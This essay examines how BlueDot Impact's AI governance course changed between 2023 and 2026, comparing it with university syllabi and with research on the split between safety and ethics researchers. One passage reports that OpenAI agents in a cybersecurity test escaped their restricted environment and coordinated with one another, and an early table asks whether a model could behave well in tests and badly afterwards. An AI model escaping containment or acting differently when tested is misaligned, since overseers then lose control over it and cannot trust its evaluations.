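BlueDot Impact has rebuilt its governance course at least twice. In 2023, participants followed a single argument from the dangers of advanced AI to treaties between countries. In 2024 and 2025, they surveyed existing laws, company policies and a range of proposals. Since early 2026, they have compared rival strategies and have had to write down which one they would defend.

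| Version | Units, in order |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Introduction to machine learning; potential catastrophic risks from AI; challenges in achieving AI safety; AI standards and regulations; closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation; closing regulatory gaps through international agreements; additional proposals; career advice |
| 2024 to 2025 | How AI systems work; the promise and perils of AI; foundations of AI governance; the AI policy toolkit; how AI is governed today; governance at frontier AI companies; proposals to govern AI; contributing to AI governance |
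| 2026 | State of play at the frontier; power, windows, and dependencies; the proposal landscape; race conditions, power concentration and governance in the limit; contested questions in AI governance; finding your leverage point |

The titles come from BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* and the course outlines in its *Unit 3* and *Unit 5*. The years are approximate because BlueDot kept editing between versions. On 13 May 2024, BlueDot Impact (2024) released recordings of several new readings, including a summary of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. BlueDot's *Governance Course* page gives April 2025 as the date of the last update, though the introduction was still from 2023. Applications for the 2026 course were open by March, when Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals Governance Track* stored a copy of the advertisement.

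Parts of the deleted reading list from January 2022 probably stayed in use for a while. Six core readings in the 2023 list are texts that BlueDot wrote in 2022, four of them about careers.

### The argument of the 2023 course

BlueDot developed the 2023 course with advice from several people in the field, including Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, and explained in the introduction how the weeks fit together. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* gives the weeks for each step. The last column of the table gives examples of questions a researcher might study after accepting each step.

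| Step in the argument | Weeks | Research questions that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Further advances in AI could cause a catastrophe, through systems that act against human interests, bioterrorism or war | 1 to 3 | Could a model behave well in tests and badly afterwards? How much could it help someone to make a pathogen? |
| Standards and regulation could reduce the risk from frontier AI | 4 | Which tests should a developer run before release, and what result should stop the release? |
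| Some states will not regulate, so a cautious group of countries could keep a lead in AI and use it to reduce risks | 5 | Which chips should the group refuse to export? How can it attract skilled researchers and stop rivals from stealing its models? |
| The group could grow through treaties that allow members to check on one another | 6 | Can an inspector detect a forbidden training run without learning a company's secrets? |

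In week 4, the core readings included *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and others, and two texts on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Week 5 included an introduction to compute governance by Lennart Heim and an article on competing for technical talent by Remco Zwetsloot, later of Horizon. In week 6, participants read Yonadav Shavit's proposal to verify compliance with rules on AI training by monitoring computing power. They also read Garfinkel's overview of new cryptographic methods, because a country might accept inspections only if they reveal nothing else about its work.

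The order matters because each step gives participants a reason to care about the next. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe may still want standards, perhaps to protect consumers, but has little reason to spend a week learning how to detect a training run. By week 6, verifying treaties looks like an obvious thing to work on, though in 2018 it was one of dozens of items in Dafoe's agenda.

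Export controls and treaties can also conflict. A government that cannot buy advanced chips because of export controls may be less willing to let the countries behind those controls inspect its data centres. Whether early controls make a later treaty less likely is a good research question, but participants could easily miss it when each policy is taught in a separate week.

BlueDot did tell participants that all of this involved much uncertainty and debate, and it assigned some alternatives. The core readings in *Unit 7* include Katja Grace's essay in favour of thinking about slowing AI down, Luke Muehlhauser's tentative ideas for American policy, and Dafoe's agenda. But BlueDot allowed only about an hour for that whole week, so participants can't have read much of Dafoe's long agenda. Objections to the starting point were optional reading. *Unit 2* lists a text on arguments for AI safety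 being less important, and *Unit 7* lists one on the role of philanthropic funding in politics.

BlueDot's technical course covered some of the same questions. Its 2023 version had a single week on governance, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*. The readings included Dafoe's 2020 essay, an essay by Holden Karnofsky that was also in the governance course, and a text on verifying agreements by monitoring computing power.

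### Counting the 2023 readings

*AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, the copy a participant made, has 40 core readings over eight weeks, excluding one marked as optional and one the participant added. The total counts OpenAI's charter and the announcement of its new corporate structure as one reading because the participant put them on one line. BlueDot lists them separately, which would make the total 41.

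The estimated reading time is 695 minutes, or a little over eleven and a half hours:

| Subject | Core readings | Minutes | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How machine learning works | 6 | 100 | 14% |
| Catastrophic risks and why safety is hard | 10 | 160 | 23% |
| Standards and regulation | 4 | 100 | 14% |
| Non-proliferation | 5 | 100 | 14% |
| International agreements | 4 | 100 | 14% |
| Other proposals | 5 | 60 | 9% |
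| Careers | 6 | 75 | 11% |

BlueDot's archived pages mostly agree with the participant's copy. For weeks 2 to 7, the core readings are the same, and the times in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8* add up to 512 minutes, against 520 in the copy. Week 1 differs, probably because BlueDot revised it after the participant had finished. It takes two hours in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, and only two of the six core readings there, both videos on neural networks, are also in the copy. The archived page for week 8 now has an exercise and no readings, so the copy is the only source here for the careers readings.

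Participants spent more time on why AI might be catastrophic than on any one response to it. The two weeks about international competition and agreements took another 200 minutes, or 29% of the total.

BlueDot wrote 11 of the 40 core readings, counting one it published under the name of its course series, AI Safety Fundamentals. Open Philanthropy staff wrote four: three by Karnofsky and one by Muehlhauser. Together, the course's provider and its main funder account for 15 of the 40, or 38%.

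That figure sounds worse than it is. Four of BlueDot's 11 texts are in the careers week, where an organiser has good reason to write its own guide. Others are primers or compilations, which can cover several people's views more quickly than the originals. Muehlhauser's policy ideas would be a reasonable choice for a course on American policy regardless of who employed him.

In another respect, the count understates the funder's connection to the list, because it includes only the funder's own employees. A wider count would add readings by people at grantees such as GovAI. Even that would not show whether the money affected what anyone wrote, or whether BlueDot would have chosen different texts with a different funder. Counting authors or minutes also doesn't show what the texts argue, how carefully people read them, or what a group said about them afterwards. The count covers only a single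 quarter.

### The survey of 2024 and 2025

BlueDot dropped the single line of argument in the next version. Participants learned what policymakers can do and what governments and companies were already doing before they reached proposals for the future in the seventh of eight units.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, on the risks of AI, now began with its benefits. The core readings started with why people build AI systems and included Dario Amodei's optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. One core reading argued that transformative AI is very hard to achieve, a doubt that had previously appeared in the optional readings. The 22 optional readings covered subjects including wrongful arrests, military targeting and the views of traditional religions.

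Participants also spent more time on existing law. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* covers AI regulation around the world and the California governor's veto of a safety bill, with optional readings on the European Union's AI Act, China's rules and the OECD's principles. Someone could have finished the 2023 course able to explain how a treaty on AI training might work but knowing little about any AI law already in force.

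The policy unit added resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with dangerous AI that regulation has failed to stop. Two core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* are about it. Resilience raises questions that had little place in the argument of 2023, such as how a hospital should prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. BlueDot made room by cutting older material. In another version of *Unit 4*, *Frontier AI Regulation* is no longer a core reading, and BlueDot's own primer on safety standards has become optional.

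Most of the long-range thinking in BlueDot Impact's course is in *Unit 7*, the unit on proposals. Its eight core readings include ones on if-then commitments, compute governance, international institutions and defensive technology. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, by Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, is also a core reading. It argues that people in the field should state what success would look like and how they expect to reach it, which had become the basis of a unit by 2026.

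### Rival strategies in 2026

The current course has fewer units and more work in each. BlueDot once described it as a 25-hour course and recommended taking another of its courses first. It has since lengthened the course and dropped that recommendation.

In BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, part of the third unit, participants read an IAPS report that sorts nine "strategic visions" for AI by whether companies or governments are in control and whether control is centralised or spread out. IAPS rates each vision for feasibility and for the risks of an AI takeover, war and concentrated power. Participants also read a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that examines what five American proposals assume about who decides and whether their mechanisms would work.

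Participants then compare two plans from a scenario called AI 2040. Plan S is a moratorium on frontier development, while Plan A lets development continue under international checks as long as it meets safety conditions. AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S but recommends Plan A. BlueDot Impact's *Face off* warns participants about this preference and adds a treaty summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a shutdown. Participants may reject both plans if they name a premise the plans share and explain what follows from rejecting it.

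The fourth unit assumes that AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion. Participants take the strategy they liked best and look for the point at which it would fail. They then write a one-page brief on how the strategy would have to change to work in this scenario, and what the downsides of those changes would be.

In the fifth unit, participants choose a contested question and write roughly a page on where they stand. BlueDot has finished two of these questions and still marks three others as work in progress, including how much control governments should have over AGI.

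BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* is about models that anyone can download and run. Its core readings include a framework by Sayash Kapoor and others for judging how much risk such a model adds to what already exists, a study of Chinese open models, and a paper on how decentralised training weakens compute governance. Its introduction declares that the old question of whether to be open at all "is no longer live", because good open models are already widespread. Participants can still argue that companies should stop releasing the most capable ones, and one core reading is about when that would be right, but the introduction makes a general ban look out of date before they begin.

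The other finished question, BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, also covers who should slow it. The readings begin with a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, who asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development. Participants also read Anthropic's safety policy, OpenAI's account of how it paces its own work, and articles from MIRI's draft treaty. The opposing readings are by Nick Bostrom, on the benefits people now alive would lose if development were delayed, and Nora Belrose, who argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire. Whatever they decide, participants must answer the strongest objection from Bostrom or Belrose.

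Both subjects had been marginal three years earlier:

| Subject | Core readings in 2023 | Core readings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | None with the subject in the title | Six, taking 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Slowing AI development | One, by Grace | Nine, taking two hours, besides those on Plan S |
| Verifying an agreement | Shavit's paper and Garfinkel's tour of cryptography | A verification plan from AI 2040 and articles from MIRI's draft treaty |

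Verification is the canonical question that has changed least. Participants in 2026 still need to know whether countries could check on one another, since neither plan would work otherwise. *Superintelligence Strategy*, now a core reading, suggests that countries might instead deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate AI.

Concentrated power has become prominent less directly. It appears in the title of the fourth unit, in IAPS's ratings and in the scenario for the one-page brief. But in BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, the two texts on it, one about AI-enabled coups and the other about extreme power concentration, are optional. The course's author urges anyone who hasn't read the one on coups to do so. The same page also lists coups among the subjects participants have just read about, so the text may have been a core reading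 until recently.

### The dispute over an "AI race"

In 2023 the case for keeping a lead depended on the idea that less cautious countries were trying to catch up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of an AI race is based on thin evidence and is partly self-fulfilling, because a government that believes in the race has a reason to join it. If he is right, researchers should spend less time on how the United States can stay ahead of China and more on what China's government is trying to do.

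In 2026, BlueDot Impact's unit *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* includes this argument only among its optional readings. Its core readings do include an account of how China views and responds to the risks of AI. Two units later, the course's author introduces *Superintelligence Strategy* as a test against "the geopolitical reality that states will race". Participants who do only the required work therefore learn to plan for a race without reading the course's best argument for doubting that one exists.

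This arrangement can reasonably be defended as preparation for the worse case, since a strategy that works even if countries race is safer than one that needs them to cooperate. But preparing for a race can help to cause one, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues. Comparing the two texts would take perhaps half an hour.

### How new questions enter the course

Much of the new material responds to recent events. In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and coordinated with one another on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. BlueDot Impact rebuilt part of its opening unit around the incident. In *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, participants read an independent investigation by the evaluator METR and then the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document in which OpenAI describes the model and its risks. They look for what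 METR left unresolved and what a government would still need to know.

The next unit now opens with a legal analysis that concluded it was unclear whether anyone had to report the incident. Within months, newcomers were learning to ask who must report an AI security failure and who could investigate it. An earlier version of the opening unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, began with an essay on how fast AI might take off and an overview of theories of governance.

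Staff have also changed the course. BlueDot Impact says in a blog post about its plans that OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, led staff to conclude that its courses did not cover enough. They interviewed more than 50 experts, whose preferred strategies ranged from central government control of AI to fully decentralised development. BlueDot then adopted "defence in depth", in which society relies on several layers of protection because any one may fail. Compute governance and treaties appear in only one of its five layers, the one for preventing the training of dangerous models. The others include detecting dangerous abilities and adapting the economy.

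BlueDot decided to hire a specialist to design and run each course, starting with governance. Specialists would also identify gaps in the field, recruit people to fill them and help those recruits find jobs. This role gives one employee a lot of influence over which questions several hundred newcomers take seriously. A previous governance specialist, Luke Drago, co-wrote a series of essays on how AI could transform the economy and later co-founded a company.

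The current course has a more personal voice than the 2023 lists. Its author writes that the deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* "in my opinion already roughly describes the strategic picture". An essay by Richard Ngo in the same unit discusses centralised and distributed agents in the abstract. The course's author applies it to governments and warns participants that "the governance reading is mine, not his". Participants can argue more easily with a view presented as one person's than with a list that appears neutral, though a beginner may still defer to the person who wrote the course.

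BlueDot makes smaller changes all the time. In an earlier version of the fourth unit, an essay by Michael Nielsen was optional. Nielsen doubts that alignment is the right goal, and thinks the deeper danger is the power that knowledge gives to whoever has it. BlueDot has since made the essay a core reading and moved another of his essays to the optional list.

BlueDot reported in 2024 that participants particularly valued the live discussions, and it has kept them in each version since. It is less clear whether participants have ever persuaded BlueDot to add or drop a subject. A few changed their own copies of the reading list. The participant who kept the 2023 list added a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro on AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety.

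### What happens in a discussion group

In 2024, each participant in BlueDot's *AI Governance Course* spent two to three hours a week on readings and written exercises, then joined a two-hour video call with a facilitator and about five others, according to the course page. Groups later grew to about eight. BlueDot also offered AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, an adapted version that ran for five consecutive days, with two hours of study and an hour and a half of discussion each day.

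Facilitators led activities and encouraged participants to disagree with one another. In the first unit of the 2026 course, for example, a group plays the oversight board of an AI company, with government powers that no real board has. Participants next map the institutions that do exist. Few of these have both the legal authority to act and enough staff, access and technical skill to do so, and participants distinguish the ones with the authority from the ones with the capacity.

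The written exercises are similarly structured. In the exercise on slowing development, participants must specify what they would restrict, who would decide, on what evidence, and what would allow work to restart. They then apply their rule to what OpenAI has reported about its own practice and work out what the rule would have stopped. This is good training for policy research, because a vague proposal fails quickly. But participants practise on questions BlueDot picked, so anyone who would rather write about liability or labour law has to do it in their own time.

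The 2023 and 2024 courses ended with a four-week project on a subject of the participant's choice. BlueDot gave people who wanted ideas a list of projects it thought valuable. Participants met weekly with others working on similar topics, and some used their projects in job applications. The 2024 to 2025 version made two collections of project and research ideas core readings in its last unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8*. Participants didn't have to choose from these ideas, but doing so made sense for newcomers who had four weeks and no topic.

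### The closing unit

The course has had a unit on careers since at least 2023, when participants read separate guides to work in strategy research, American policy, European policy and China. In 2026 the unit is mainly a long writing exercise, which BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* sets out in full.

Participants spend about 20 minutes on what they now believe and which uncertainties could change their minds. They spend another 15 minutes on three to five things that need to happen, and note for each whether anyone is already doing it well and what is holding it back. The last 25 minutes cover their own skills, location, savings, contacts and free hours. They must name the one thing they would work on if they could do nothing else for six months, and say how they would spend a grant of $1 million. At the end they commit to one action within 30 days and write a six-month plan.

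Some of the prompts assume that the danger is near. One has participants choose whether people have "years to get it right" or "months to get it right", with no option for decades. Another has them imagine that an AI catastrophe has happened by 2030 and decide what they wish they had started today. Someone who finished the course thinking the danger is remote would find these hard to answer. But participants also share their plans with the group and ask for the strongest argument against them, including the argument that the work is not important.

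BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* then lists fellowships from GovAI, Horizon, IAPS and Talos. Open Philanthropy's 2024 call for proposals included all four among its examples of training. A participant who takes BlueDot's advice will therefore move from one organisation in the funder's network to another, though BlueDot may simply have listed the best-known programmes. BlueDot also points people to its own grants for changing careers.

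The policy page in the last unit of the technical safety course, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, similarly recommends the governance course and the GovAI and IAPS fellowships. Anyone who wants to keep reading without applying for anything can join BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club*, which meets online each week to discuss a paper or proposal and starts with a summary for those who have not read it.

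### What participants thought of it

BlueDot's 2024 page has three endorsements. Matthew Bradbury, an economist who went on to analyse AI risk for the British government, called the course the first step in a career in AI safety and was still friends with people from it. Alexandra Souly, who credited the course with a change of career, found funding to leave a job, returned to university and later joined the UK AI Safety Institute. BlueDot chose these comments for an advertisement, so they show that the course can matter a great deal to someone, but not how often it does.

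An independent blog post, *a playbook for securing ai*, describes the experience of taking an unspecified BlueDot course. Its author remembers filling pages of a notebook with frantic notes. The course treated what happens when somebody misuses AI with a "relentless urgency" that the author admits to not having fully appreciated at first. The post is favourable, but a sceptic could read this description as a complaint.

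Critical accounts are rarer, partly because people who lose interest in a free course seldom write about it. The Harvard participant who found some readings dated and others irrelevant was taking a local adaptation of the course, though readings could become dated in any course in this field. BlueDot revises its course often, which is a reasonable response to that problem but also means that alumni who took it three years apart may have few readings in common.

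The third endorsement on the 2024 page, by Michael Aird, an adviser at IAPS, is more about the reading list than the teaching. Aird thought it was probably the best public list on AI governance and often recommended it, including to new members of Aird's research team. Some researchers will therefore have learned the subject from BlueDot's list at work, without applying for the course.

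## What the courses left out

Most omissions from a reading list are harmless. An omission deserves attention if other teachers of the same subject cover the topic, or if researchers in the field consider it important.

### Two university courses on AI governance

Stanford's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) was planned as a 20-session course for students of law, computer science, communication and political science. Its four instructors are a law professor, a political theorist and two computer scientists. Purdue's *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI* (Schiff and Shankar, 2026) covers how companies govern their own use of AI. Each student picks a listed company, takes the role of its head of AI governance and writes a 10- to 12-page strategy for its board.

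The table compares these with the 2023 and 2026 versions of BlueDot Impact's governance course.

| Subject | BlueDot Impact, 2023 and 2026 | Persily and colleagues, Stanford | Schiff and Shankar, Purdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No unit | One session, with six readings | One required paper, on racial bias in a healthcare algorithm |
| Labour | No unit | Half a session, with seven readings | One required report, on generative AI and American jobs |
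| Privacy and surveillance | No unit | One session | No reading on it by title |
| Market power | No unit, though the 2026 course covers concentrated power in general | Half of each of two sessions | No reading on it by title |
| Military use | No unit, though war is one of the dangers in 2023 | No session; one paper on wargames | No reading on it by title |
| Countries outside the US, Europe and China | No unit | Most of one session, with readings on India, Singapore and Africa | One optional article on global approaches to AI ethics |
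| Catastrophic risk | Two weeks in 2023; a premise of most units in 2026 | Part of the opening and closing sessions | One optional article |
| Compute | Readings in two weeks in 2023; core readings in 2026 | About half a session, plus readings on thresholds in American law | No reading on it by title |
| Treaties | One week in 2023; core readings in 2026 | Part of one session | No reading on it by title |

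BlueDot's participants learned far more about treaties and computing power than students at either university did, and very little about discrimination, jobs or privacy. The 2024 and 2025 version of BlueDot's course was somewhat broader, but its texts on wrongful arrests and military targeting were optional.

Lack of time explains some of the difference. Persily and colleagues assigned 218 pages for the session on discrimination alone. At two minutes a page, that is more than seven hours, or well over half of the reading time in BlueDot's entire 2023 course. But BlueDot had time for a shorter treatment. An hour on discrimination would have taken less than 9% of the reading time, and BlueDot gave 75 minutes to careers.

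The two courses also introduce catastrophe differently. Stanford's students begin with *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, and read it alongside *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread more like earlier inventions. They also read Helen Toner on the unresolved debates. Students therefore have to weigh catastrophe as one of several predictions. BlueDot's 2023 course put the main objections in its optional readings.

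The lists do overlap. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a core reading in BlueDot's current course, is also on the list for Stanford's final session. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which BlueDot assigned in the previous version of its course, is a supplementary reading for Stanford's first session.

The university courses also have gaps. Stanford's has no session on whether to slow AI development, a question BlueDot now covers in detail, and spends little time on how countries could verify an agreement. At Purdue, the only reading mainly about catastrophic risk is an optional magazine article on how the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed. Purdue students could learn to write a company's AI policy without hearing of compute governance. BlueDot's course might prepare someone to criticise a draft treaty but leave them with no idea how a hospital should check an algorithm for bias.

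None of the three courses has a unit on the military use of AI. Stanford's session on national security covers chips, export controls and international oversight. The closest reading, a comparison of language models and human experts in wargames, is in a session on what it means to be human. Specialists in arms control and the laws of war may teach the subject elsewhere, but a newcomer who relied on any of these courses would miss it.

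A Harvard course listed by the Berkman Klein Center studies the public debate about AI. It divides the participants into "accelerationists", who expect AI to improve life dramatically, "safetyists", who worry about catastrophe, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI will be transformative and want more attention to existing problems such as bias. Guests from each group speak to the class. The labels are crude, since someone can worry about both bias and catastrophe, but students learn early that informed people disagree about which questions matter.

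### Whether a course may choose its scope

BlueDot can reply that a specialised course has to leave things out. It has also been fairly open about its limits. In the introduction to the version of *Governance Course* last updated in April 2025, BlueDot described the readings as a way to understand how to reduce extreme risks. On its current page, BlueDot responds to a question about whether the course covers AI ethics by saying that it focuses on frontier AI and AGI, so applicants have to guess how much ethics remains. BlueDot also tells them that most of the examples are American, with others from Britain, the European Union and China.

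This defence is stronger for the current course than for earlier ones. BlueDot used to call the course "AI Governance", so a newcomer in 2023 could reasonably have taken it for an introduction to the whole subject. The current name, *Frontier AI Governance*, is more accurate.

BlueDot's older name for its series, AI Safety Fundamentals, is harder to judge because people disagree about what AI safety is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. By that definition, a study of biased hiring software would be safety research, and a course on the fundamentals ought to mention such work. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk about their work.

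If so, BlueDot was following its field's usage. That is reasonable among experts, but many beginners first learn from such a course which harms people in the field mean by "safety", and they may not notice that the word could also cover others.

### Problems that the field's own researchers recognise

University courses serve different students, so it may be fairer to compare these courses with the research that people in the field regard as relevant. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI governance* (2023) sorts this research into work on the problem, work on the options for dealing with it, and concrete proposals. Maas deliberately included studies of present-day AI and even other technologies if they held lessons for governing more advanced systems.

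Several problems in the review had no week of their own in BlueDot's 2023 course:

- AI could increase inequality and damage democratic politics.
- Armed forces could build machine learning into the systems that control nuclear weapons, or an autonomous ship could provoke a rival into escalating a conflict.
- Existing competition law may affect how companies develop AI.
- Countries in the Global South, or groups of small island states, could act together to influence AI.
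- AI systems might themselves suffer.
- A few people's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can spread until many people seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

Maas describes a "deference cycle" in forecasting. Reading lists copied from one another can mislead in the same way, so beginners would have benefited from a warning about it.

A subject without its own week could still come up. The 2023 course treated war as one possible route to catastrophe. Maas's review also covers the danger that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, which is close to a topic in BlueDot's current optional readings, the extreme concentration of power.

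BlueDot could not have used the review to plan that year's course, since Maas mentions an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. A survey with more than 500 notes also would not have fit into 12 hours of reading. Maas estimated that even the review captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions.

A stronger objection is that some of the missing subjects, such as competition law, affect the ones BlueDot taught. Suppose the leading AI companies considered agreeing to delay their next models until they had better safety tests. A competition authority might ask whether rivals may lawfully agree to hold back a product, and the companies might refuse to sign until they had an answer. Anyone designing such an agreement needs to know some competition law, even if they have no interest in consumer prices.

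Research on discrimination can be useful in the same way. The review's examples of failed safety engineering include car designs that were dangerous for female drivers and pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, that put patients with darker skin at risk. Maas attributes these failures to engineers focusing too narrowly on the technology. The cases are relevant to people writing safety tests for frontier AI because they show that a device can pass its tests and still fail a large group of people whom the testers did not consider.

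### Rival courses, fellowships and reading lists

Teaching people from other parts of the world does not necessarily change the readings much. *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* is Abungu's plan for a 2025 seminar for ILINA, a programme in Nairobi that trains African researchers in AI safety. Nine of the 12 weeks are about the technology and its governance, and three are about how to do research. Abungu told participants that the seminar did not focus on any particular jurisdiction but would refer mostly to the United States and the European Union. A paper Abungu co-wrote on why countries in the Global South should care about advanced AI is only a suggested reading.

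Participants study the EU's AI Act because it is one of the few detailed AI laws. But a researcher in Nairobi might get more practical use from a week on the options for a country with few advanced chips and no frontier AI company.

Abungu's seminar keeps the usual subjects but encourages participants to doubt the standard answers to them. Participants have to read Helen Toner's case against non-proliferation, the strategy to which BlueDot gave a full week in 2023. They also discuss whether people overstate the danger from frontier AI, and what fairness requires in AI safety.

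Newcomers can also look for fellowships with other funders or politics. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has supported people who study harms such as algorithmic discrimination. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, trains conservatives in AI policy, and the Cosmos Institute supports people who want AI to strengthen human autonomy. TechCongress sends technologists to work in Congress.

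These programmes give newcomers a choice of colleagues and priorities, but a different funder does not necessarily create a different canon. People develop a canon when they keep reading and recommending the same texts. A fellow in a congressional office may spend one month on privacy and the next on chips, depending on which bill the office needs help with. A fellowship that mainly provides a job may do less to create a canon than a free course whose syllabus anyone can copy.

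Data & Society, a research institute in New York, has published something closer to a competing reading list. Its *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* recommends ten texts for people who want to understand AI as part of a social and political system. It argues that this approach has a long history in safety engineering and so is not an alternative to safety.

The list begins with *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They observed that major AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems, while saying they were investing heavily in AI safety. Governments were also becoming interested, and Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing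 technical agenda could not answer critical questions about AI, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit its present and future dangers.

Suppose a medical chatbot gives safe answers in every laboratory test. A hospital then uses it as a reason to employ fewer nurses, and nobody notices when a patient misunderstands the advice. An engineer who tested only the chatbot would miss this danger, which comes from how the hospital uses it.

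Lazar and Nelson's criticism applies more to technical safety research than to governance courses, which are largely about institutions. But the institutions BlueDot's participants study are mostly governments and AI companies. The readings give much less space to workers, patients and others affected, so BlueDot only partly answers the criticism.

Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes one attempt to bring the two sides together. Lazar helped to organise the two-day meeting in November 2023, where AI safety researchers met researchers who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Such a meeting could produce the texts that a broader syllabus would need, though it does not itself change what beginners read.

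### How separate safety and ethics researchers are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the best numerical evidence of a divide. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI safety or ethics. They narrowed the collection by searching for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to filter out irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

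Roytburg and Miller divided the number of safety terms in each paper by its total number of safety and ethics terms, so a score of 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. They classified 2,874 papers as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics, and only 609, or 9.5%, as mixed.

They then looked at who had written papers together, using only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

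It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. The reason is that a collaboration across the divide counts once in the overall total but also counts against each group separately. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

- safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

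If these people had chosen their co-authors at random, about 51% of the collaborations would still have been within one field. They therefore strongly prefer colleagues in their own field.

The calculation also uses only two groups, although Roytburg and Miller classified 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, as mixed. It must have either excluded these authors or assigned each of them to one side, so the 83.1% figure is a poor guide to how often researchers who use both vocabularies cross the divide.

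Roytburg and Miller also found that the connections between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the general shape of the network, in which some authors have very many collaborators. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields were within five steps of each other, compared with an expected 21.5%.

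None of this shows that training caused the divide. Roytburg and Miller did not ask where the researchers they studied had trained or what they had read. Their study covers technical conferences, while many governance researchers publish reports through think tanks. People can also learn a great deal from each other's work without writing a paper together.

The study does provide some evidence on the complaint, as Roytburg and Miller describe it, that AI safety's focus on unlikely catastrophes takes talent, money and attention from harms that already affect marginalised people. The complaint could apply to a reading course, since someone who spends a career on treaties cannot also spend it on discrimination. But the sample contains slightly more ethics papers than safety papers, so safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences. Counting papers cannot show whether there would have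 been even more ethics research without the growth of AI safety.

Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from the other direction, that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on. A course could use both complaints in one exercise, in which participants ask whom a proposed safety test would fail to protect and then write a requirement precise enough for an engineer to follow.

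### Whether the community reinforces its own ideas

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which studies how people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI produce and spread ideas. An "epistemic culture" is the habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. Ahmed did the research with colleagues from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton.

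Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where this happens: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research on AI safety, and prize competitions. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk had merged into one community, and that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthened each other. As members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach people who have never visited the forums.

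The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates online. The student later builds language models at a technology company and reads the community's research in the evenings. Eventually the student realises that this community has shaped several of their major life decisions and is starting to influence how everyone else thinks about AI.

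Courses were not one of the study's four sites, though a governance course could easily be part of such a story. Careers advice is the closest of the four, since an adviser may recommend a course and an organiser may later recommend a job. Even so, the study supports only a suspicion that courses work the same way. To test it, someone would have to follow participants from their first reading to their later work.

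Ahmed and colleagues also chose to describe this community in depth rather than examine parallel ones closely. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how unusual the community is. Economists, for example, also train their students, read one another's papers and award prizes to colleagues. Self-reinforcement becomes a problem when a group keeps a mistaken idea that outsiders would have corrected.

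Critics and defenders can both cite the history of the funding. In 2022, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the community through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but the community continued to grow. A defender could argue that people must have had reasons other than that money to stay, though a critic could reply that other donors with similar interests remained to support them.

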